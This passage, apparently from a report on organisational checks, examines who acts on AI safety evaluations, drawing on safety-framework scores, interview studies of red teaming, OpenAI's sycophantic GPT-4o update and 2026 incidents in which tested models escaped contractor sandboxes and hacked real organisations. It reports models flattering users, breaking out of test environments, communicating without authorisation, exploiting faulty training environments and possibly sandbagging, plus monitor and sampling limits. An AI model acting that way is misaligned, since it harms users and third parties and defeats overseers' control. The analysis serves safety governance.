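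Both arguments are credible, and none of these sources compares the same check as advice and as a gate under the same deadlines. People are probably more tempted to bypass a gate if it is often wrong, hard to satisfy, or slow to bypass legitimately. A gate that often raises false alarms may still be worth having if it guards against a severe fault, but it needs someone who can decide on a waiver within the hour and whose own deadline is not at stake. DORA advises companies to make the normal approval route fast enough for emergencies. If a separate emergency route is much quicker, people have a reason to describe ordinary changes as urgent.

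## Who runs safety evaluations in AI companies, and who acts on the results?

A safety evaluation, like the unit check on the pump, changes nothing until somebody acts on the result. Acting on an evaluation can cost far more than acting on the pump check, because the company may have to hold back its main product.

A company can run these evaluations at several points. During training, it can test intermediate versions of the model to catch dangerous abilities early. It can test the model again before its own staff start using it, since a capable model with access to the company's code and servers could do damage before any customer sees it. Before release, evaluators can test the safeguards that customers will encounter. Some testing has to continue after release, because people find new ways to misuse a model even when it hasn't changed.

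At each point, someone has to design the evaluation, run it, review the results and decide what to do about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Developers assessing their own model would have the same conflict of interest as team B's manager would have in granting her own waiver.

### What the published frameworks promise

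Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, as they promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. These are policies on how a company identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve with a standard that draws on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

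Under that standard, a company sets two thresholds before it knows the evaluation results, one for danger and one for the strength of its safeguards. For cyberattacks, the danger threshold might be that the model breaks into a simulated network in one attempt out of ten, and the safeguard threshold might be that the safeguards block 99% of requests for such help (both numbers are invented). If the model crosses the danger threshold and the safeguards don't meet theirs, the company pauses development or release until they do.

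Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the text does not mention a practice to 100% if it meets the highest standard. A practice that the text covers only partly, with few details, gets 25%. The governance score covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, and makes up a quarter of the overall score:

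| Company | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

Across the twelve frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%. Anthropic gets 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere get 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven frameworks get 0% for involving internal auditors. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. An evaluation under such a policy is closer to an advisory check than to one that can block development or release.

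The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, against a median of 17%. Governance therefore seems to be the area where companies could improve most by copying what competitors have already adopted, so the low scores there look like an organisational problem. Even the best provisions on risk analysis are weak, probably in part because nobody yet knows how to do it well, which makes the low scores in that area at least partly a technical problem.

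All these scores rate what companies publish, not what they do. A company may have strict internal procedures that it doesn't publish, or ignore the ones it does. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance, for example, reflects gaps in its framework and doesn't measure how the company makes decisions. Conversely, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released a model without the accompanying report its framework had led people to expect. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

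Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind and Meta almost the same score, whereas AI Lab Watch gave them 20% and 5% in a separate assessment. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to assessing only the explicit commitments in the frameworks. They did this work at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came second for governance. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

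### Little time and borrowed deadlines

Research on employees' experiences mostly concerns "responsible AI", a broad term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do or affect this work in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants.

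More than 120 of the studies reported that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff, and companies assigned software engineers to building models first. People who wanted to test a model for bias often had to work within timelines and budgets set by the model's developers or the product team, so some managed only superficial tests. Leaders frequently resisted their work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

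More than 120 studies also found that practitioners lacked the knowledge to do the work well, including people whose job it was. Some applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that justified the model. More than 100 studies described tools and guidelines that were too abstract to use in daily work. The most frequently reported barriers therefore involve priorities, skills and unsuitable tools.

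The review gives less prominence to ownership, but it mentions unclear responsibility for documentation, and review boards that often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the main development process. It also says that the developer of a general-purpose model may have no access to data from the people who use it, while a company that builds an application on the model may know little about how the developer designed it. Each company then has only part of the information needed to judge whether the application is safe.

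Before about 2023, fairness tests usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. More recent studies describe dedicated roles and established procedures, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. A company can therefore make evaluation part of the job, though Deng and colleagues still found large differences in staffing between this work and core development.

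As with the counts of barriers in digital engineering, the number of studies that mention a barrier does not measure how much harm it does. The interviewees were mostly engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists, with fewer executives, lawyers and product managers, so the research contains far more accounts from people who wanted more time than from the managers who refused it. Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

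### Testing just before release

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, for example by asking for dangerous instructions in disguised form. The red team attacks the system, and the blue team defends and repairs it. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did this work or managed closely related work. They included company employees, contractors, five university researchers and people on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

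Eleven people described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four said it started just before public release. By then, a serious finding can be unwelcome because it may require redesigning the product. One contractor said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that they should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later.

Another contractor attacked weather-forecasting software. His team generated fake disaster reports, which at first amused managers so much that they considered using them in a social media promotion. Then the team got into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The contractor said the weakness was in the system's architecture and the defenders had no means of repairing it. The managers' reaction was an organisational barrier, but a more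 receptive manager would still have faced this technical one.

Red teams were also usually smaller and more junior than their opponents. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another, all four red teamers were part-time interns. An intern who finds a serious fault can report it but has little authority to insist on a delay.

Outside pressure sometimes gave the findings more weight. When one interviewee tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, the first results fell short of Apple's standard for release in the App Store, which put pressure on the team. Elsewhere, outside rules encouraged people to do only the minimum. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained that regulators were unlikely to single it out, so it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company. Some red teams spent their time checking whether a model would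 produce words on a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. This rule is clear and easy to automate, but it misses harmful answers that contain none of the listed words.

The study also offers some support for separating assessors from developers. One interviewee thought that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults suggested by the training method, and became less creative. In several organisations, the same person attacked the system and recommended repairs. This is efficient in a small team, but it makes that person partly responsible for the defences they are testing.

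Several results may be specific to China or to the products involved, which included tools for teaching, therapy and shopping. Ren and colleagues recruited through social media and personal contacts, and heard only one side of each dispute. The managers who stopped an attack might have had reasons the testers didn't know about, such as a risk to a live service.

### Why engineers listened to the lawyers

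If late involvement and lack of authority are the main problems, a team that is involved early and can refuse permission should have more influence. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*. In 2022, they interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. These systems choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees.

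All the companies had a team responsible for fairness, under various names. They also had legal teams, which decided what data the engineers could use. The engineers spoke warmly of the lawyers but found it hard to work with the fairness teams, even though they valued their feedback. There were several differences between the two:

| | Legal team | Fairness team |
|---|---|---|
| When it joined | At the start, when engineers requested data | Usually after the model had gone into testing with real users |
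| What it gave engineers | Clear rules, with reasons | Feedback that engineers sometimes could not understand or apply |
| Effect of its advice | A refusal was final | Most engineers could decide whether to follow it |

One engineer said that when the lawyers refused something, "it is a clear 'no'", and the team knew the reasons. The fairness specialists sometimes used terms from psychology or communication studies that the engineers didn't know. When the specialists joined halfway through a project, they also had to ask what the engineers' abbreviations meant, and some commented on designs the engineers had already replaced.

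Whether teams followed the advice also depended on how much work it created. One engineer said his team would normally comply if the fairness team wanted a single feature removed from the model, but would need a broader discussion if the advice involved a lot of work. All the interviewees spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and most were neutral about spending more because their organisations rewarded other results. The fairness teams had no control over the time available to fix the problems they identified.

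Part of the difference between fairness teams and lawyers lies in the questions they answer, so it doesn't follow that fairness teams should behave more like lawyers. Lawyers can usually answer "May we use this data?" with a yes or no before anyone builds the model. "Does this system treat sellers and buyers fairly?" has several possible meanings, and the answer depends on how users behave after launch. Engineers often wrote more than five new measures of fairness during a project because the existing ones didn't fit. They also received advice that they agreed with but could not carry out, because the problem came from the design of the underlying model.

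Safety evaluations test some behaviours that are easier to define in advance than others. For example, a company can state a clear rule that a model must not give working instructions for a particular weapon, and can involve the evaluators before training begins. It is much harder to say in advance what would count as manipulating a user.

Following the advice to separate assessors from developers need not cause poor cooperation. The legal teams were just as separate from the engineers as the fairness teams were, yet the engineers worked well with them. Cooperation seems to suffer when a separate team joins late, lacks current information and has no clear rule to apply. A company could keep its assessors independent and still tell them about design changes every week.

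This small study included only the engineers' side. It shows that the engineers found the lawyers easier to work with, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers made the systems fairer. Yan and colleagues also note that earlier research often found tension between AI staff and lawyers, who may see a test for unfairness as a source of legal liability. A legal team with real authority might block an evaluation.

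### A score of 0.5

Sometimes a team completes an evaluation and accepts the result but doesn't know what to do with it. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on products built with language models, between February and May 2025. Seventeen of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

One interviewee's team measured "groundedness", or how well the documents customers provided supported a chatbot's answers. The team chose this measure partly because its members objected to it least. The interviewee asked the developers what they would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. She worried that the team might ignore results it disliked.

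The researchers identify two reasons for this gap. First, a result may be too vague to show what to fix. Another team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman who found it patronising. The team took her seriously but did not know whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the whole conversation. Second, even a precise score may not reveal the cause. A chatbot's poor answer can come from the language model, its instructions, the documents the system retrieved, or a combination. One interviewee described having to develop a separate set of tests to find out which part was responsible.

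Both reasons are mainly technical, but in the groundedness case the team could also have decided in advance what score would lead it to withdraw the product, even without knowing what would cause a low score. Stelling and colleagues want safety frameworks to include pairs of thresholds so that companies decide early when to stop. Thresholds don't show how to repair a model, however, so a company that has good thresholds but hasn't diagnosed the problem could be left with a product that it can neither release nor fix.

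There was also resistance at the end of projects. One interviewee described reporting problems late in development, without a solution to offer, and watching the team launch the product anyway with a promise to deal with them later. He said nobody would ever invest in fixing the problems after that. He preferred a method that linked each test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet.

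The figure of 17 out of 19 counts the people who described this difficulty, not how often evaluations failed to produce change. The researchers specifically asked about challenges, and they chose people without much dedicated support for evaluation. A large AI company has more specialists and, unlike most of these interviewees, can inspect and retrain its own model.

### Sorting the barriers

Very few of the people in these studies work on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees mostly used models that other companies had trained. Yan and colleagues studied recommender systems, and most of Ren and colleagues' company interviewees tested particular applications. Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 concerned older kinds of machine learning, and called for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic,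 xAI and Google DeepMind. The barriers below may well apply at those companies, but these studies don't establish that they do.

| Kind of barrier | What practitioners described | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Unclear responsibility for documentation | Deng and colleagues |
| Ownership | Nobody would say what the team would do about a bad score | van der Maden and colleagues |
| Handover | Fairness specialists joined late and commented on old designs | Yan and colleagues |
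| Handover | Model developers and application developers each lacked the other's information | Deng and colleagues |
| Authority | Managers ordered testers to stop an attack that was succeeding | Ren and colleagues |
| Authority | Engineers could decline the fairness team's advice | Yan and colleagues |
| Technical difficulty | Teams could not trace a poor result to its cause | van der Maden and colleagues |
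| Technical difficulty | Tests before launch could not predict how users would behave | Yan and colleagues |

Lack of time and staff, the most widely reported organisational barrier, does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It is closest to authority, because a manager decides how engineers spend their week. But a start-up with six employees may not have anyone to spare, in which case naming an owner or improving the handover would help little.

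In these studies, weak authority and low priority seem to matter more than uncertainty about who is responsible. The recommender engineers clearly owned their systems, and the fairness teams existed to give advice, but there was no agreement about which advice the engineers had to follow. In the red teaming study, the testers often knew exactly who could act on a finding, but that person did not want to hear it.

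### What differs from ordinary software

Engineers at Google or Ericsson would recognise most of these problems. Evaluating AI models adds further difficulties, the first of which is uncertain measurement. A program that compares two units gives the same answer every time, but a language model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, so an evaluation has to estimate how often it complies.

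Suppose that a model gives working help with an attack in one of every 1,000 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that an evaluator who tries 300 times sees no failure at all is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the model to help at least once, yet the evaluation would find no successful attacks about three times in four. Running more attempts in the evaluation would reduce this uncertainty, but they take time and money, and somebody with authority has to decide how many are enough.

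Repeating a poor test doesn't fix it. A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the evaluators did not find the right way to bring it out. Stelling and colleagues also mention that an advanced model might conceal what it can do (sandbagging). A manager who wants to launch can cite this uncertainty as a reason to go ahead, while an evaluator can cite it as a reason to wait. Neither is misreading the result, so the company needs a rule about who has to prove what.

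A second difference is that no single line of code causes a harmful answer. When the pump script finds a mismatch, somebody can change a number. A company whose model helps with cyberattacks might retrain it, filter out certain requests, monitor users or give access to fewer people. In a large company, different teams may well be responsible for these remedies, and they can disagree about who should act, as they can over a mismatch between two artefacts. Because the finding concerns the whole model, sending it to the owner of one component may not resolve it. The person responsible for the whole model can choose among the remedies, but probably also has a launch date to meet.

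Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier research showing that improving one part of a machine-learning system can make another part worse. After retraining a model to refuse more requests, a company would therefore also have to repeat other evaluations, including those for ordinary usefulness. This adds work beyond the change itself and gives other teams a legitimate interest in the decision.

The third difference concerns payment. Many companies bring in outsiders to evaluate their models, but Deng and colleagues argue that this work is not truly independent when the company pays for it, chooses what to assess and sets the terms. This is less new than the other two differences, since firms that test ordinary software for security weaknesses also work for the companies they test. But an outside evaluator of an AI model may depend on its developer for access as well as income, because only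 the developer can provide an unreleased model. The contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win shows how pressure to be lenient can arise inside a testing firm, although Ren and colleagues do not say whether the client's money caused it.

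## What do AI companies' release and incident records show?

Researchers have interviewed few people who work on frontier models, but the companies that train these models have published accounts of specific releases and failures. These accounts include dates and decisions that interviews rarely supply. However, the companies are describing themselves, and they published most of the accounts after something had gone wrong in public.

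### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. It flattered them, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) mentions that when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication, ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

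The company's own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four kinds of review before a launch:

| Review | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
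| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No failure mentioned |
| Trials with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for deception and false statements, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

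OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before the launch, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The researchers may not have had a reliable enough test, which would be a technical barrier. Or they may have had one, but nobody was responsible for moving it from research into the release process, which would be a failed handover. A week after the launch, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the process, so a usable test was probably nearly ready.

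The favourable user trials were weaker evidence than they seemed. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly, and for this update OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. It also used the same kind of rating as one measure of success in the trials. A model trained to earn approval should do well on that measure, whether or not its answers are good for users. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it relied on several tests that all missed the same problem.

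The only remaining check was the expert testers, who had not named sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because the testers felt something was wrong. They launched it because the users in the trials had liked it. The company now calls this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and user trials outweigh the testers' concerns.

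I'd be careful with that judgement, though, because it depends on how often the testers are right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about an update that then caused no trouble. Ignoring their doubts was understandable if they had similar ones about most of the updates, but much less so if this was the only time.

The testers' concern reached the people making the decision, so poor routing is not the explanation. The testers lacked both authority and a clear finding. In a Georgetown Law brief, four former technology officials of US government agencies ask who was accountable for authorising the release. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and names no person or team.

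OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to an early trial, and explain known limitations in its release notes. According to Georgetown Law, as of the end of July 2025 the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent checks of them.

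OpenAI seems to have later adopted at least part of the idea. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", where alignment means that a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. But this process was one of several measures to secure the development of a model with dangerous hacking skills, so it is not evidence that a flattering chatbot would now fail its review.

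### One contractor and three AI companies

AI companies also rely on checks that other firms run. Irregular, a start-up, tests models for hacking ability by having them attack simulated companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models being tested by Irregular had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, though this is not evidence of an incident there. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected.

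Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Irregular supplied a test environment with internet access, while Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had none. A short script could have checked for this mismatch by trying to reach an outside address before each evaluation started. Neither company knew about the fault until July 2026.

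None of the companies has said who was supposed to confirm that the environment was sealed. They also describe the cause differently:

| Company | Its description of the cause | What it said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which left internet access open | Monitor evaluations continuously and examine its vendors more rigorously |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A misconfiguration in the testing environment | Review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and escalation with outside testers |
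| Meta, 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Investigate |
| Irregular, later in August | Internet access that was on unintentionally | Document each set-up and agree it with the customer |

OpenAI's description comes from its statement on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026), Meta's from The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Irregular's from its own *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

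Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" implies that both sides contributed, whereas Meta's wording puts the fault on the contractor. Both accounts could be accurate if the two customers had different arrangements with Irregular. Irregular plans to agree each set-up with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that the earlier agreements were unclear. Each side may have assumed that the other had tested the network, but nobody has confirmed this.

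Anthropic also says that both companies could have prevented the incidents, and that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible because if both companies take full responsibility, each will check the work, whereas splitting the responsibility may leave some of it unchecked.

Besides responsibility for the network, there is the governance of decisions to reduce a model's safeguards during an evaluation, which Senator Blunt Rochester's office raised in a letter to Meta (2026). Companies reduce safeguards deliberately, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. But this makes it much more important that the test environment is sealed, and the company that supplies the model can insist on proof of that before handing the model over.

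### Three months in the logs

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a different test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the related incident on 29 July.

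The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months before anyone looked for it. Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a second letter in September, he complained that the company had not answered.

Irregular gives a technical reason for the delay. Nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms constantly. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Anthropic similarly found six among the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless runs would have produced about 1,410 false alarms alongside the six incidents.

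Reviewing a sample would not have been reliable either. Anthropic says that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, without giving the size. If the sample had been a random tenth, the chance of including at least one of the six runs would have been

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. These difficulties affect checks after the event. They don't explain why nobody tested the connection beforehand, which would have required no judgement about what the model was doing.

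The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem at about the same time but noticed it much sooner. It had deliberately allowed internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, and models from OpenAI and another company did things it had not authorised. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had more reason to watch the network because it knew the connection was open. It had also never told the models explicitly how they could use the internet.

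### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the changes. The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
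- The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because models facing an impossible task often look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt states which systems the model may attack.
- A monitor watches each run, and stops it and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the second sentence is false but the first still applies.

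On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" its partners to commit to these practices. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic calls them requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The practices act as a gate if Anthropic withholds the model from any partner that doesn't comply. Anthropic is well placed to enforce this because testers can't get an unreleased model from anyone else. It has not said whether its own staff will also check a partner's network or accept the partner's word.

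Since April, Anthropic had been running a company-wide security programme. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The company said the programme missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Time and management support were clearly available, and the fault was in the one place where another company did the work. This is good evidence that boundaries between companies matter for safety evaluations, although it is a single case and relies on Anthropic's own diagnosis.

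### Flags that reviewers dismissed

The August post also describes an automated check within Anthropic, unrelated to outside contractors. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks, called environments, that a program scores. Some are faulty and let a model earn a high score without doing the task, which can teach it to cheat. Automated monitors look for such faults, and a person then decides whether each finding is real.

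By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and repair them in the meantime. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and each had to pass a new review before it could return to training.

This resembles Google's week of work on its FindBugs backlog, except that the owner of a flagged environment at Anthropic had a strong reason to fix it, because the environment stayed out of training until somebody did. At Google, code remained in use while its unfixed warnings stayed in the backlog.

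Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the owners to make the monitors more precise. Improving precision may matter more in the long run, since a reviewer who sees many mistaken flags will be tempted to dismiss the next one.

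The company has also acted on weaker signals. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its work, and they discarded three days of training. The decision was probably easier because they didn't have to miss a public launch date or ask another company to change anything.

In two other cases, a check or observation existed but did not reach everything or everyone it needed to. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's own risk report, that the filters did not run on its contractors' chats with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. Casar's September letter notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an internal team saw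 the models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the significance of this observation. Like the e-mails at Knight Capital, it was correct and early, but it did not lead anyone with authority to step in.

### Time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Georgetown Law's brief lists this news story among the events that preceded the GPT-4o update two weeks later. It also lists two products that OpenAI launched that year before publishing their safety reports. OpenAI may still have tested those products on time, but outsiders can't tell until the reports appear.

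OpenAI attributes the GPT-4o failure to missing and inadequate tests. It doesn't mention a shortage of time, although the timing might suggest a connection. Another two weeks of the same offline evaluations would probably have produced the same good scores. But the expert testers had already noticed something, and with two more weeks of conversation with the model they might have worked out what it was.

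Outside testers also work quickly. Irregular says a typical round of evaluations takes 48 to 72 hours and includes thousands of simulations or more. It doesn't say who sets these deadlines. Checking an internet connection takes minutes, so the deadlines alone don't explain the fault, but a team in a hurry is more likely to reuse an old set-up without rechecking it.

OpenAI has also lengthened testing when it thought the risk justified it. In July 2025, it postponed a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests because published weights "can’t be pulled back". Withdrawing the GPT-4o update, by contrast, took about a day. Testing a reversible release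 less is reasonable if somebody watches it closely afterwards, but some ChatGPT users still had the sycophantic version for several days.

### When results delayed a release

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented recent case of evaluation results changing a release. In early August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, a threshold defined in the company's safety framework. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

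The model came out on 3 September, nearly four weeks after that announcement. By then OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the threshold, and it restricted the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The evaluation therefore delayed the release and limited what most customers received.

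Unlike the concerns about GPT-4o, this finding belonged to a category that OpenAI had already agreed to treat as serious, so nobody had to argue from a feeling that the model was slightly off. OpenAI also acted without proof that the model had the ability, because it could not rule it out. Under that rule, the company must act when the test leaves uncertainty, whereas in April 2025 it had gone ahead despite the uncertainty.

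The delay can't be attributed to the evaluation alone. The Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks as a result. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. A company under public scrutiny has more reason to be cautious, and nobody can say whether the same test result would have delayed the model when there was less scrutiny.

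### What companies leave out

Most of these accounts exist because a failure became visible. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI and Meta published their disclosures about Irregular after Anthropic's. A company has much less reason to write about an update it abandoned after a bad result, or about a faulty environment that caused no harm. The published cases therefore show that a particular kind of failure is possible, but not how often evaluations change a release.

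Even a detailed account can be incomplete. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to discount evidence that their targets were real. It regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed from what they had said. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment, so the case still involves an organisational failure, but also a technical one. The company's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour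 this severe because they had never included an exercise of this kind.

Public statements made during a crisis can also mislead readers about who has acted. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which was pausing some work, with Anthropic, which insisted that its measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, probably including the days when the two companies appeared to disagree.

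Irregular's account is the least informative. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the company gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that it also gave no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no way for outsiders to verify improvements. Without named owners, outsiders can't tell whether anyone is responsible for a promised fix. Confidentiality may explain some of the gaps, since Irregular timed its report to follow its customers' statements, but giving a count or a date would not necessarily identify a victim.

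The larger companies also avoid naming decision-makers. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless" approach to incidents, a common practice in software that encourages people to report mistakes without fear of punishment. This helps people learn about faults, but a public account written this way can leave out the information needed to judge whether ownership was the problem. A company should be able to say that a role was vacant, or that two teams each thought the other was responsible, without blaming a person.

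Outside investigators can learn more, as the SEC did at Knight Capital and NASA's board did after the loss of the Mars orbiter. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. Assembling material for METR led Anthropic to discover the missing transcripts before the investigation began.

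## Which ways of organising checks have worked, and would they work for safety evaluations?

Google and Facebook have both persuaded large numbers of developers to act on automated checks, and their engineers have described three ways of organising the work that helped. The published figures date from 2018 and 2019 and come from the teams that built the tools. A fourth way is evaluation by outsiders, which is routine in finance and consumer products, and AI companies have made large promises about it since September 2026.

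### Repairing old faults before blocking new ones

Error Prone is a set of checks that Google built into its Java compiler. The first check looked for a mistake in using a function that stops a program when a value is missing. The programmer gives the function the value and an error message. If the two are in the wrong order, the function tests the message, which is never missing, so the test always passes.

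Turning this check on immediately would have broken the build of every Google project that contained the mistake. To avoid this, the Error Prone team first ran the check over the whole codebase and had a program write a correction for each fault, as Sadowski and colleagues describe. A second program split the corrections into small changes, one project at a time, tested them and sent them to the teams that owned the code. The check became a compiler error once the owners had approved all the changes. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to Error Prone.

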